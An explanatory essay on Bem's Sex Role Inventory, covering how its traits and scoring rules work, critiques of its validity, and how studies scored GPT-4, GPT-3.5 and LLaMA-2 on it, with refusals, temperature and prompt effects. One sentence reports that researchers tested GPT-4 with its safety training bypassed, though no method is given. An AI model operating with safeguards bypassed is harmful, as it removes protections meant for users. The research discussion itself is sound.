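# Gender-role self-description in language models: Bem's Sex Role Inventory and what its scores mean for a machine

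## Bem's inventory and how it is scored

Bem's Sex Role Inventory is a questionnaire for studying gender roles. Respondents rate how well each of 60 traits describes them, from 1 ("Never or almost never true") to 7 ("Always or almost always true"). The masculinity score is the average rating for 20 of the traits, and the femininity score is the average for another 20. The remaining 20 count towards neither score. Sandra Bem, at Stanford University, introduced the inventory for use with people in *The Measurement of Psychological Androgyny* (1974). The publisher, Mind Garden, still sells it, and its page *Bem Sex Role Inventory* lists an average completion time of ten minutes and a minimum age of 16.

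More recently, researchers have tested language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the same traits. They have reported that some models are "slightly masculine" and others "undifferentiated". Understanding these labels requires knowing what makes a trait masculine or feminine on Bem's lists, and how much a different scoring rule can change the label for the same answers.

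### The single scale that Bem replaced

Psychologists had been measuring masculinity and femininity since the 1930s, nearly always on a single scale. Lewis Terman and Catharine Cox Miles, whose 1936 test set the pattern, collected word associations, reactions to inkblots and statements of interest, and kept the items that men and women answered most differently. Liking nursing or babies moved a respondent's score towards the feminine end, and disliking them moved it towards the masculine end. Because the test produced only one number, nobody could score high on both masculinity and femininity.

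In 1973 the psychologist Anne Constantinople reviewed tests of masculinity-femininity. Dean and Tate (2016), in *Extending the Legacy of Sandra Bem*, list the assumptions she found in them: that differences between men's and women's answers are the best definition of masculinity-femininity, that it runs along one line from extreme masculinity to extreme femininity, and that a single score captures it. She objected that test-makers had accepted these assumptions without evidence.

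Bem designed her inventory to measure masculinity and femininity separately, so that it could test the old view that they are opposite ends of one scale. If that view were right, people who scored high on one would almost always score low on the other, and the second scale would be redundant. Bem gave the inventory to 917 students at Stanford and at Foothill, a nearby junior college. A correlation of −1 between the two scores would have meant a perfect trade-off, but she found correlations between −.14 and .11 in the four groups (men and women at each college). For these students and these traits, knowing one score gave almost no information about the other.

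### How the traits got onto the scales

Bem and several students first listed about 200 traits that seemed to them positive and either masculine or feminine in tone. They added about 200 more that seemed neither masculine nor feminine, half of them positive and half negative. Bem then gave the whole list to 100 Stanford undergraduates, half of them men and half women. Forty received it in the winter of 1972 and 60 the following summer.

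These judges rated how desirable each trait was for a man or a woman, rather than describing themselves or people they knew. They answered questions such as "In American society, how desirable is it for a man to be truthful?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Each judge answered only for a man or only for a woman. A trait qualified as masculine if male judges and female judges, in both the winter and the summer group, rated it significantly more desirable for a man than for a woman. A trait qualified as feminine if all of these groups rated it significantly more desirable for a woman. Bem picked 20 masculine and 20 feminine traits from those that qualified. A trait qualified as neutral if its desirability did not differ appreciably between the sexes and if male and female judges agreed on how desirable it was overall.

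The masculine list includes "self-reliant", "assertive", "analytical", "acts as a leader" and "willing to take risks". The feminine list includes "affectionate", "compassionate", "soft spoken", "sensitive to the needs of others" and "does not use harsh language". The words "masculine" and "feminine" are also items on their respective lists. Half of the neutral traits are desirable ("helpful", "truthful", "reliable") and half are undesirable ("conceited", "jealous", "inefficient"). The form's 60 items rotate through masculine, feminine and neutral traits, starting with "self-reliant", "yielding" and "helpful". The online version from PsyToolkit, a site for running psychology questionnaires, groups the items by scale instead, with a note that mixing them might be better.

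Bem classed a trait as masculine if students in 1972 thought American society considered it more desirable in men than in women. Terman and Miles would instead have classed it as masculine because men claimed it more often. Whether men are actually more analytical than women, for example, played no part in Bem's selection. The scales therefore reflect a stereotype of what is desirable, taken from one campus in one year. The stereotype was strong. On average, male judges rated the desirability of the masculine traits at 5.59 for a man and 2.90 for a woman, and that of the feminine traits at 5.61 for a woman and 3.63 for a man. Female judges gave similar ratings.

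The rule was also relative, so a trait could get onto the feminine list without being very desirable in anybody, as long as the judges thought it more acceptable in a woman than in a man. "Gullible" and "childlike" are both on that list.

Bem associated masculinity with an instrumental orientation (a focus on getting a job done) and femininity with an expressive one (a concern for the welfare of others). Many psychologists now call the masculinity and femininity scales "instrumental" and "expressive" instead. They can then describe "assertive" as an instrumental trait and "compassionate" as an expressive one without assuming that either is tied to gender.

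### The 1974 scoring: a difference and a t-ratio

Write *M* for the masculinity score and *F* for the femininity score, each the mean of 20 ratings. The simplest summary is the difference score:

$$D = F - M$$

Negative values lean masculine and positive values lean feminine. Bem's preferred index was a refinement of this, Student's *t*, which takes account of how scattered the respondent's ratings are:

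$$t = \frac{F - M}{\sqrt{(s_M^2 + s_F^2)/20}}$$

Here $s_M$ and $s_F$ are the standard deviations of the respondent's own 20 masculine and 20 feminine ratings. A half-point difference between the two averages therefore gives a larger *t* when the ratings within each list hardly vary than when they jump between 1 and 7. Bem classed a respondent as feminine if *t* reached 2.025 (the usual threshold for statistical significance with 40 ratings), as masculine if it reached −2.025, and as androgynous if it lay between −1 and 1. She called the ranges in between "near feminine" and "near masculine". Researchers without a computer could approximate *t* by multiplying the difference score by 2.322, and the two indices correlated at .98 in her samples. She described the cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary and invited others to adjust them.

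The average Stanford man scored 4.97 on masculinity and 4.44 on femininity, and the average Stanford woman scored 4.57 and 5.01. These differences are real, but the groups overlapped a great deal. Only 36% of the men were classified as masculine and 34% as androgynous, while 8% of the women were classified as masculine. The scores were steady over time. When 56 of the students filled in the inventory again four weeks later, their masculinity scores correlated at .90 with their earlier ones, and so did their femininity scores.

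Bem used the 20 neutral traits to measure socially desirable responding, the tendency to choose answers that make one look good. She reversed the scores on the ten undesirable traits and averaged all 20. Students who scored high on this measure also tended to score higher on masculinity (a correlation of .38 for men and .19 for women) and femininity (.28 and .22). The *t*-ratio was almost unrelated to it (.08 and .04), partly because agreeing with any of the 40 masculine and feminine traits raises the score on that trait. Respondents who rate themselves generously therefore raise both their masculinity and femininity scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared increase.

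### Four classes instead of three

Under the 1974 rule, someone who averages 6 on both scales and someone who averages 2 on both counted as androgynous, because both have a difference score of zero. Bem (1977), in *On the utility of alternative procedures for assessing psychological androgyny*, asked whether it was worth telling them apart. She gave the inventory and several other questionnaires to 375 male and 290 female undergraduates, and reanalysed her earlier laboratory experiments with the low scorers separated out. People low on both scales had lower self-esteem than people high on both and were less responsive towards a kitten, and the men among them reported confiding less in others. On four other questionnaires, and in two of the three earlier studies, the two groups did not differ significantly. Bem acknowledged that the results were inconsistent but concluded that the distinction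 was worth making.

Most later researchers classify respondents into four groups. Carver, Vafaei and colleagues (2013), in *Gender Differences*, describe the usual procedure, the median split. The researcher finds the sample's median masculinity and femininity scores, then counts each respondent as high or low on each scale. Respondents who are high only on masculinity are classified as masculine, those high only on femininity as feminine, those high on both as androgynous, and those low on both as undifferentiated. In their version, a score exactly on the median counts as high.

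"Undifferentiated" therefore means "below this group's median on both scales", and the label is a poor guide to the ratings themselves. By definition, about half of any sample falls below each median, so if the scales are independent, about a quarter of the sample will be undifferentiated even when everyone in it has claimed most of the traits. The same answers can also get different labels in different samples. Carver and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Mary Anne Sedney, in which a respondent with 5.00 on both scales could get any of the four labels, depending on which of four American colleges supplied the medians. The respondent would be androgynous by the medians of Stanford students, for instance, but masculine by those of students at Michigan.

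Unlike subtraction, the median split also doesn't correct for a respondent's tendency to rate everything high or low. The split is applied to each score separately, so respondents who rate everything high tend to be classed as "androgynous" and those who rate everything low as "undifferentiated".

Some researchers avoid sample medians by borrowing the medians from Bem's own student samples. Others use a fixed number, usually 4, the midpoint of the scale. *Gender Differences Influence Gender Equality Awareness, Self-Esteem, and Subjective Well-Being*, a 2022 study of schoolchildren in China, used 4 with a shortened list of 14 masculine and 12 feminine traits. PsyToolkit also labels people undifferentiated when both scores are below 4. A fixed cut-off does not depend on who else took the test, but setting it at 4 biases results toward "androgynous". The average Stanford student of either sex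 scored above 4 on both scales, so this rule classifies the average student as androgynous and makes "undifferentiated" a rare and rather extreme result.

In 1981 Bem produced a short form of the inventory with 30 traits, ten of each kind. She shortened the list using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which items rise and fall together. The short form is scored the same way, but each mean is taken over ten ratings instead of 20. It leaves out "masculine", "feminine" and "athletic", as well as less flattering feminine traits such as "gullible" and "childlike". Femininity scores can be higher without those less flattering traits. *Gender Differences in Self-Estimated Intelligence* (Reilly, Neumann and Andrews, 2022), which used the short form with Australian students, reported sample medians of 4.60 for masculinity and 5.30 for femininity. The medians in *To be assertive or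 not to be assertive*, a 2022 study that used the full inventory in Italian, were 4.40 and 4.65.

### One respondent, several labels

Suppose a respondent averages 4.30 on the masculine traits and 4.80 on the feminine ones, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.2. The difference score is 0.50. The *t*-ratio is 0.50 divided by the square root of (1.96 + 1.44)/20, or about 1.21, and Bem's shortcut gives 0.50 × 2.322, or 1.16. Suppose the same respondent averages 4.50 on the masculine traits and 5.10 on the feminine ones when only the short form's 30 traits are counted.

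| Scoring rule | Cut-offs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| *t*-ratio or its shortcut (Bem) | ±1 and ±2.025 | near feminine |
| Fixed midpoint | 4 on both scales | androgynous |
| Medians from *To be assertive or not to be assertive* | *M* 4.40, *F* 4.65 | feminine |
| Short form, medians from Reilly and colleagues | *M* 4.60, *F* 5.30 | undifferentiated |

The respondent is the same in every row. The example is invented, and its scores were deliberately set close to several cut-offs, but many real people also score close to a cut-off because a median falls in the middle of the sample. The two scores and their difference carry more information than the label, which is almost impossible to interpret without the cut-offs behind it.

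### What Bem thought the scores showed

Bem first argued that androgynous people are more flexible. In her account, strongly sex-typed people (masculine men and feminine women) hold themselves to an internal standard of what suits their sex and avoid whatever falls outside it, while androgynous people can be assertive or yielding as the situation requires. She tested this by giving people the inventory and then putting them in situations that called for one kind of behaviour or the other. In one, the experimenter's accomplices contradicted the participant's opinion and pressed for agreement, so doing well meant staying independent. In another, the participant had a kitten to play with. Bem expected androgynous people to do well in both. Dean and Tate judge the results mostly supportive, but add that nobody has replicated them and that androgynous women did no better than women high on masculinity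 and low on femininity.

By the end of the 1970s Bem had become uneasy with praising people for being both masculine and feminine, because this still treated masculinity and femininity as real parts of a person, when her point had been that a culture creates them. In 1981 she proposed gender schema theory, which was about thinking rather than personality. A schema is a network of associations through which someone takes in information, and a gender schema sorts things by their link with male or female. According to the theory, sex-typed people are unusually ready to sort information this way, including information about themselves, so their self-concept comes to follow the schema.

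On the earlier view, a woman's high femininity score and low masculinity score are evidence of her range of behaviour, whereas on the later view the gap between them is evidence of how she processes information, and the traits themselves matter less. Mind Garden still describes the inventory both as a measure of self-reported traits and as a measure of how far respondents spontaneously sort information about themselves into masculine and feminine.

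### Sex, gender identity, gender role and traits

A feminine score on the inventory does not show that the respondent is, or feels like, a woman. Sex is physiological. Gender identity, as the term is used here, is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man or neither. A gender role is the set of expectations that a culture attaches to women or to men. Describing one's own traits is different from all three. A person who rates herself 7 on "assertive" is describing her assertiveness, and she may never have thought of it as a masculine quality.

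Respondents to the Bem inventory describe only their personality traits, apart from the two items "masculine" and "feminine". The link between these traits and gender roles comes from judges in 1972, who rated how desirable they thought society considered each trait for a man or for a woman. No item concerns the respondent's sex or gender identity.

Carver and colleagues gave a 12-item version of the inventory to 278 people aged 65 and over in Natal, Brazil. Using a median split, they classified 18% of the men and 19% of the women as masculine, and 16% of the men and 20% of the women as feminine. They concluded that sex and gender role are different things. A reading less favorable to the inventory is that the traits no longer had much to do with gender for these respondents, which is close to what its critics say about it in general.

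### How a language model comes to give a rating

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. If the text is a request to rate "gentle" from 1 to 7, the rating is whichever digit this process produces. Many current models first generate a passage of reasoning in the same way, and the digit then depends on that passage too.

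The probabilities come from training. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. At that stage, the model continues a half-finished questionnaire roughly as its apparent respondent might. The developer then turns the model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding the answers preferred by human raters, or by other models applying written guidelines. The resulting assistant has a fairly stable manner. It is polite, obliging and quick to mention that it is an AI, and researchers who give a model a personality test are usually questioning this assistant. Some of the qualities that developers aim for appear by name on Bem's form, across all three of its categories: "helpful" and "truthful" are neutral traits, "analytical" is a masculine one and "understanding" is a feminine one.

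The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the question, any earlier conversation and any instructions a developer or researcher has placed before them. A persona prompt is an instruction to take on a particular character.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Suppose that for "gentle" a model gives the digit 5 a probability of 60%, 4 a probability of 30% and 6 a probability of 10%. At temperature 1 the program draws from those probabilities, so a researcher who asked ten times would expect about six 5s, three 4s and one 6. Lower temperatures make the most probable token even more likely. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the researcher would see a 5 practically every time and could not tell that 4 had been a fairly likely answer.

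## How language models were tested and what they scored

Two research groups have given the whole Bem inventory to language models and published the scores. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is ChatGPT?*, tested five models. Barua, Brase and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychology of GPT-4*, tested one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-4, with a different procedure. The two groups got opposite results on whether GPT-4 scores higher on masculinity or femininity.

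### Ten shuffled runs, numbers only

Huang and colleagues built PsychoBench, a set of thirteen psychological questionnaires, including the Bem inventory, with a program that gives them to a model and scores the answers. They ran the Bem inventory on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and GPT-4, and on the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. According to their conference slides, *On the Humanity of Conversational AI* (2024), the GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 versions were the June 2023 releases, labelled "0613".

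Huang and colleagues began the prompt by telling the model that it was a helpful assistant "who can only reply numbers" within the range of the scale. They then repeated this restriction, gave the questionnaire's instructions, explained each point on the scale, listed all the items and asked the model to score them one by one. They required numbers partly because numbers are easy to process and partly because models often decline to answer questions about their opinions and experiences. They set the temperature to 0 for the OpenAI models and to 0.01 for LLaMA-2, which does not accept zero.

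Huang and colleagues gave each model the inventory ten times, shuffling the items before every run because a model's answers can depend on the order of the questions. For comparison, they took the scores of 151 workers in Montreal from an earlier study. The 75 men and 76 women were in their mid-thirties on average.

Ten runs of one model are more like one person filling in the form ten times, with the items in a different order each time, than like ten people. The standard deviation across runs mostly measures how much the model's score varies with item order, whereas the standard deviation in Montreal measures how much people differ from one another.

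Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with its safety training bypassed, and the ten runs fell across all four of Bem's classes.

### The paper form at three temperatures

To avoid elaborate prompts, Barua and colleagues sent GPT-4 a single text file with the inventory's instructions and questions, essentially as a person would see them on paper. They did this at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and aimed for five complete sets of ratings at each.

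GPT-4 often refused to answer, with replies such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings or emotions". Barua and colleagues therefore allowed up to 50 attempts at each temperature to collect five sets of ratings. For the 100-item HEXACO personality questionnaire, another test in their study, 50 attempts at each temperature yielded one usable set at temperature 0, five at 0.5 and two at 1. They give no such count for the Bem inventory, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 rated the traits readily or only after dozens of refusals. It must have produced at least two sets at each temperature, because they report a standard deviation for all three.

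Barua and colleagues classified the results by the difference score. They treated scores between −0.5 and +0.5 as androgynous, scores from −0.5 to −1 as near masculine, and scores from +0.5 to +1 as near feminine. Scores beyond those were masculine or feminine. Their androgynous band is slightly wider than Bem's. Her cut-offs for the *t*-ratio, converted with her shortcut, correspond to difference scores of about ±0.43 and ±0.87.

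### The scores

The table gives the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets. The differences for the first five models and for the Montreal workers come from rounded averages, so they could be off by up to 0.1.

| Respondent | Source | Masculinity score | Femininity score | Difference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Huang and colleagues | 5.6 (0.4) | 5.6 (0.4) | 0.0 |
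| GPT-3.5-turbo | Huang and colleagues | 5.8 (0.4) | 5.6 (0.2) | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | Huang and colleagues | 4.1 (1.1) | 4.7 (0.6) | +0.6 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | Huang and colleagues | 5.6 (0.3) | 5.5 (0.2) | −0.1 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | Huang and colleagues | 5.3 (0.2) | 5.4 (0.3) | +0.1 |
| GPT-4, temperature 0 | Barua and colleagues | 5.00 (0.26) | 4.70 (0.07) | −0.30 |
| GPT-4, temperature 0.5 | Barua and colleagues | 5.40 (0.36) | 4.90 (0.24) | −0.50 |
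| GPT-4, temperature 1 | Barua and colleagues | 5.20 (0.45) | 5.04 (0.22) | −0.16 |
| Montreal men | Huang and colleagues | 4.8 (0.9) | 5.3 (0.9) | +0.5 |
| Montreal women | Huang and colleagues | 4.6 (0.7) | 5.7 (0.9) | +1.1 |

Four of the five models in the first study showed almost no lean toward masculinity or femininity. They scored high on both scales, rating most of Bem's masculine traits and most of her feminine traits as usually true of themselves. Huang and colleagues point out that these four scored higher on masculinity than the Montreal men and close to the Montreal women on femininity.

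That comparison depends heavily on the Montreal sample. The men there had an average difference score of +0.5, which leans feminine, so a model scoring near zero looks masculine beside them. Among Bem's Stanford students, the same model would fall between the average man, at −0.53, and the average woman, at +0.44. The GPT-4 that Huang and colleagues tested scored +0.6, close to the average man in Montreal and slightly more feminine than the average woman at Stanford.

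### Two results for GPT-4

At temperature 0, the setting both studies used, both found a femininity score of 4.7 for GPT-4, but one found a masculinity score of 4.1 and the other 5.0. If Barua and colleagues did obtain all five sets of ratings, this gap is about 2.4 times its standard error (roughly, the gap that chance alone would typically produce). The difference is probably real, but with so few runs it could still be due to chance.

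The standard deviation of 1.1 in the first study is remarkably large for an average of 20 ratings, since averages usually vary much less than single ratings. GPT-4's masculinity score varied more from one shuffled list to the next than the Montreal men's scores varied from man to man. People's scores are far steadier on retesting, at least when the form stays the same, as Bem found with her students. In the second study, the items presumably stayed in their printed order, and the standard deviation at temperature 0 was only 0.26. Item order is therefore one possible source of the disagreement between the studies. Other possible sources are the numbers-only instruction, the discarded refusals and the version of GPT-4. The studies differed in several of these ways at once, so their results don't show which differences were responsible.

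The title of Barua and colleagues' paper describes GPT-4 as "slightly masculine", although by their own score bands it is androgynous. If we again assume five sets at each temperature, the difference scores at temperatures 0 and 0.5 are more than three standard errors below zero, which supports a masculine lean. At temperature 1 the difference is only about one standard error below zero, which is no evidence of a lean.

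Barua and colleagues think of such tests as measuring the personality that users perceive. They suggest that the masculine lean arises because texts written from a male perspective are probably more common in the training data, but they did not test this. The explanation also does not easily account for the other study, in which a model presumably trained on much the same data leaned feminine.

### Where "undifferentiated" came from

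Huang and colleagues also sorted every run with the four-way classification. They labelled all ten runs of text-davinci-003 and of each of the two LLaMA-2 models "undifferentiated", along with eight of the ten GPT-3.5-turbo runs and six of the ten GPT-4 runs. They labelled the rest "masculine". From these counts they concluded that language models tend towards "undifferentiated" with a slight inclination towards masculinity, and their slides carry the headline "Bias towards Masculinity". They also concluded that the inclination grew as OpenAI's models became more closely aligned with human preferences.

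These labels are hard to reconcile with the scores. "Undifferentiated" is supposed to mean low on both scales, yet the smaller LLaMA-2 averaged 5.6 and 5.5 out of 7. Of the five models, GPT-4 was labeled "masculine" most often but had the lowest masculinity score.

Huang and colleagues describe their rule as checking whether the mean score exceeds the median within each subscale. They do not give the medians or say whose they are, so the cut-off is unclear, although the paper contains enough information to rule out most possible cut-offs. As part of a check on whether questionnaire scores match behaviour, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo four persona prompts and repeated the inventory under each.

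| Role given to GPT-3.5-turbo | Masculinity score | Femininity score | Labels over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful assistant (default) | 5.8 | 5.6 | 8 undifferentiated, 2 masculine |
| Ordinary person | 4.7 | 5.2 | 6 undifferentiated, 3 masculine, 1 feminine |
| Hero | 6.6 | 5.8 | 10 undifferentiated |
| Liar | 5.5 | 4.4 | 9 undifferentiated, 1 feminine |
| Psychopath | 6.3 | 1.7 | 8 feminine, 2 androgynous |

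In the psychopath role, the model rejected nearly every feminine trait, yet the rule classified it as high on femininity in all ten runs. In the hero role, it scored 5.8 on femininity but was classified as low in all ten. No fixed cut-off, including the midpoint of the scale and the Montreal median, can produce both results. The median of a model's own ten runs can't explain them either, because about half of the runs would then normally be classified as high.

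One rule that would fit compares the mean of the 20 ratings on a scale with their median, and counts the run as high on that scale if the mean is above the median. Suppose that in the psychopath role the model rates twelve feminine traits 1, four traits 2, three traits 3 and one trait 5. The mean is 1.7 and the median is 1, so the run counts as high on femininity. Suppose it also rates fourteen masculine traits 7, three traits 6, and the last three 4, 3 and 3. The mean is 6.3 and the median is 7, so the run counts as low on masculinity, and the label is "feminine".

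The ordinary assistant's results make sense under the same rule. If it rates most traits 6 but a few, such as "gullible" and "childlike", 1 or 2, the low ratings pull the mean below the median. When this happens on both lists, the run is classified as "undifferentiated" however high the scores are. In its four "masculine" runs, GPT-4 might even have rated most of the masculine traits low and a few high.

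This is an inference from the published numbers, and Huang and colleagues do not confirm it. Whatever the rule was, it could label a femininity score of 1.7 "feminine", so the labels do not have their usual meanings. Without the labels, the only evidence of a bias towards masculinity is the comparison with Montreal and difference scores of −0.1 and −0.2 in two of the five models.

### The same scores under other rules

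The next table applies three ordinary rules to the average scores from both studies, and the results are quite different. The first rule uses the difference-score bands from Barua and colleagues. The second counts a score above 4 as high. The third uses the medians that Reilly and colleagues found among 228 Australian students, 4.60 for masculinity and 5.30 for femininity.

| Model | Difference-score bands | Midpoint of 4 | Australian medians |
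|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | androgynous | androgynous | androgynous |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | androgynous | androgynous | androgynous |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | androgynous | androgynous | androgynous |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | androgynous | androgynous | androgynous |
| GPT-4 (Huang and colleagues) | near feminine | androgynous | undifferentiated |
| GPT-4, temperature 0 (Barua and colleagues) | androgynous | androgynous | masculine |
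| GPT-4, temperature 0.5 (Barua and colleagues) | androgynous, on the border of near masculine | androgynous | masculine |
| GPT-4, temperature 1 (Barua and colleagues) | androgynous | androgynous | masculine |

Text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and both LLaMA-2 models are androgynous under all of these rules, although Huang and colleagues labelled at least eight of each model's ten runs "undifferentiated". GPT-4's label depends on both the rule and the study.

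The midpoint column is not very informative, because a cut-off of 4 favours the label "androgynous". *Gender Differences Influence Gender Equality Awareness, Self-Esteem, and Subjective Well-Being* classified 60% of its 284 Chinese schoolchildren as androgynous under this rule.

The Australian medians come from the short form, so 5.30 is probably too strict a standard for femininity scores from the full inventory. The Italian study that used all 60 items found medians of 4.40 and 4.65. By those medians, GPT-4 is androgynous at all three temperatures in the second study, though at temperature 0 its femininity score is only 0.05 above the median. GPT-4's classification in the first study changes to feminine, by the same margin.

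Using medians for a model also raises a more basic problem, because medians have to come from a group and a language model has no obvious group of its own. The researcher has to borrow one, and has no particular reason to choose Australian students over Italian adults or Montreal workers.

### Refusals and forced answers

Language models give unusable answers to questionnaires often enough to affect the results. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave six models 21 questionnaires with 777 questions in total, without adding any instructions. On average, 70% of the answers were usable. The rate was 87% for Google's Gemini 2.0, 57% for GPT-4 and 50% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Xie and colleagues also count excessively neutral answers as unusable. In one of their examples, a model asked whether it prefers meeting new people at a party or talking to old friends might reply that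 both are equally important.

Researchers can drop such answers, ask again until they get a number, or write a prompt that forces one. Suppose a model rates twelve of the masculine traits 6 and declines to rate the other eight, including "athletic". If the researcher drops the eight, the masculinity score is 6.0. If a numbers-only prompt leads the model to rate them 4, the score is 5.2. If the model instead rates them 1, because it is not an athlete and has never led anyone, the score is 4.0. These gaps are larger than most differences between the models' masculinity scores in the two studies.

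Requiring a model to reply with only a number also makes its rating harder to interpret. On the Bem inventory, a 4 means that a trait is occasionally true of the respondent, but a model may also give a 4 because it is the closest option to not answering. Xie and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, check whether each rating agreed with the explanation that came with it, which is impossible when the prompt permits only numbers.

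Asking again until the model complies has a different drawback, because the scores then describe only the attempts on which it complied. If GPT-4 rated Bem's traits in five attempts out of 50, its scores would describe a tenth of its output, and its most typical response would be a refusal. The missing count in Barua and colleagues' paper matters for this reason. They also chose their tests partly because GPT-4 was likely to answer them, so refusals may well be more common on questionnaires in general.

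### One list or sixty requests

Both studies gave the model all 60 traits in one prompt. Because each new token depends on all the text so far, the rating for the fortieth trait depends on the 39 ratings before it. A run that begins with several 6s may continue with 6s, and a model that has just rated "assertive" high may rate "yielding" lower than it would have otherwise. Shuffling the traits for each run makes the average over ten runs depend less on any single order, but earlier ratings still influence later ones within each run.

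The alternative is to send every item separately. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. In each request, they sent the instructions, the response scale and one item, and asked for one whole number. No rating could influence another, and an unusable answer meant losing one item instead of a whole set. Missing answers still excluded models from part of the analysis, which required a model to have answered every item of a questionnaire. They used three prompts with each questionnaire, and in four of the 135 combinations of prompt and questionnaire, fewer than five of the 50 models had answered every item.

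Separate requests are less like a person's situation, because a person sees the whole form and can keep the answers consistent. The two methods measure slightly different things, and neither is obviously more correct. Nobody has compared them on the Bem inventory.

### Temperature

Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues set the temperature to zero, or as near as the model allowed, to reduce randomness. Plisiecki and colleagues deliberately kept it at 1. They were looking for patterns shared by many items, and random noise tends to weaken such patterns, so any that still appeared would be more convincing.

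Temperature can change the average rating as well as the spread. With the probabilities given earlier for "gentle", the rating is always 5 at temperature 0 but averages 4.8 at temperature 1. The effect is greater near the ends of the scale. If the most probable rating for "gullible" is 1, the model gives a 1 every time at temperature 0, and a higher temperature can only raise the average.

Barua and colleagues found that GPT-4's average femininity score rose from 4.70 at temperature 0 to 5.04 at temperature 1, and its average score on a test of sexist attitudes rose from 2.22 to 3.12 on a scale from 0 to 5. The second result puzzled them, because random variation around a true score should not change the average. That is correct for symmetrical variation, but a model's probabilities for seven digits need not be symmetrical. They suggest that a higher temperature may make the model less likely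 to give answers that its developers considered socially desirable. This is compatible with the arithmetic, since those answers would be the most probable ones and would lose probability to the rest as the temperature rose.

Identical requests can produce different answers even at temperature 0. Xie and colleagues warn of this, and Barua and colleagues' results at that setting confirm it.

### Wording, and newer models

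Neither research group tested other wordings of its standard instructions for the Bem inventory, although the persona prompts show how much wording can matter. When GPT-3.5-turbo was told to be an ordinary person instead of a helpful assistant, its difference score rose from −0.2 to +0.5, the same as the average for the Montreal men. "Helpful assistant" is also a persona, so the default scores reflect one too.

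Later questionnaire studies have been more thorough. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave 12 open models two other questionnaires, on personality and self-regulation. Each model answered every item 27 times, three times under each combination of three system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and three temperatures. Six were base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, and the other six were the assistant versions of the same models. A similar design for the Bem inventory would show whether assistant training changes the scores. The two existing studies cannot show this because they tested only finished assistants.

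There appear to be no published Bem scores for any model released in 2025 or 2026. Huang and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023, which their developers have since replaced several times. The description of language models as "slightly masculine" or "undifferentiated" is therefore based on systems that few people still use.

More recent research on gender in chatbots has mostly addressed other questions. *A database to support the evaluation of gender biases in GPT-4o output* (2025) includes questions such as "What is your gender?" and "Do you have a gender?", which concern gender identity rather than traits. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) is about how people perceive gender in text written by language models.

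## Why critics say the inventory does not measure gender even in people

Anyone who calls GPT-4 "slightly masculine" because of its ratings assumes that the Bem inventory measures masculinity. Psychologists have disputed since the 1970s whether it does so even in people. Their dispute is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. In 1979 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* printed two long critiques of the inventory, one by Elazar Pedhazur and Toby Tetenbaum and the other by Anne Locksley and Mary Ellen Colten, along with a reply from Bem. Janet Spence and Robert Helmreich, who had developed a rival questionnaire at the University of Texas, made a different criticism over the next two decades.

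### More than two groups of traits

Averaging 20 ratings into a masculinity score makes most sense if all 20 traits reflect one underlying quality. If they do, people who rate themselves high on one masculine trait should tend to rate themselves high on the others. Factor analysis, which Bem later used to shorten her list, can check this by sorting the traits into groups called factors. Bem's scoring implies two factors.

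Pedhazur and Tetenbaum found more than two factors, and also found that people's ratings on the items "masculine" and "feminine" had little to do with their ratings on the other traits. Spence and Helmreich reported much the same in a 1980 review. In their analysis, the inventory produced four factors in both men and women, and one consisted of just "masculine" and "feminine", at opposite ends. People who described themselves with one of these words tended to reject the other, as the makers of the old single-scale tests had assumed, but their scores on the two lists of traits showed no such opposition.

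*Factor Analysis of Masculine and Feminine Sex-Typed Items* (1977) had already lent support to this criticism. It analyzed the answers of 126 male and 126 female undergraduates, with each student's sex included as an extra item, and found four factors. One was essentially the student's sex. Another was expressive and included 14 of the 20 feminine traits. The masculine traits split into a dominant, aggressive factor and an independent, self-sufficient one. The student's sex was not part of any of these three trait factors.

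The number of factors varied across samples. Feather's *Factor Structure of the Bem Sex-Role Inventory* found 18 among Australian students and their families. That number is less damaging to Bem than it looks, because Feather also included the 20 neutral traits, which nobody expected to fit the two scales. In 2003 Namok Choi and Dale Fuqua reviewed 23 validation studies and concluded that masculinity and femininity are more complex than the inventory can capture.

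Pedhazur and Tetenbaum also objected that people judged some of the feminine traits undesirable. A respondent may reject "gullible" and "childlike", for instance, out of self-respect. Rating both of them 1 instead of 6 lowers the femininity score by half a point, as much as the largest masculine lean reported for GPT-4. Spence and Helmreich later gave undesirable traits separate scales in their own questionnaire, with items such as "domineering" and "whiny".

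Bem replied that her critics had misread the inventory's purpose, which was to measure how closely a person's self-description matches their culture's ideas of desirable masculine and feminine traits. On this account, "self-reliant" and "dominant" belong together because American society linked both with men, whether or not self-reliant people are also dominant. The reply is coherent, but it changes what the masculinity score means. Two people can both average 4.5, one dominant but dependent and the other self-reliant but meek. Their equal scores then show only that they match the stereotype to the same degree.

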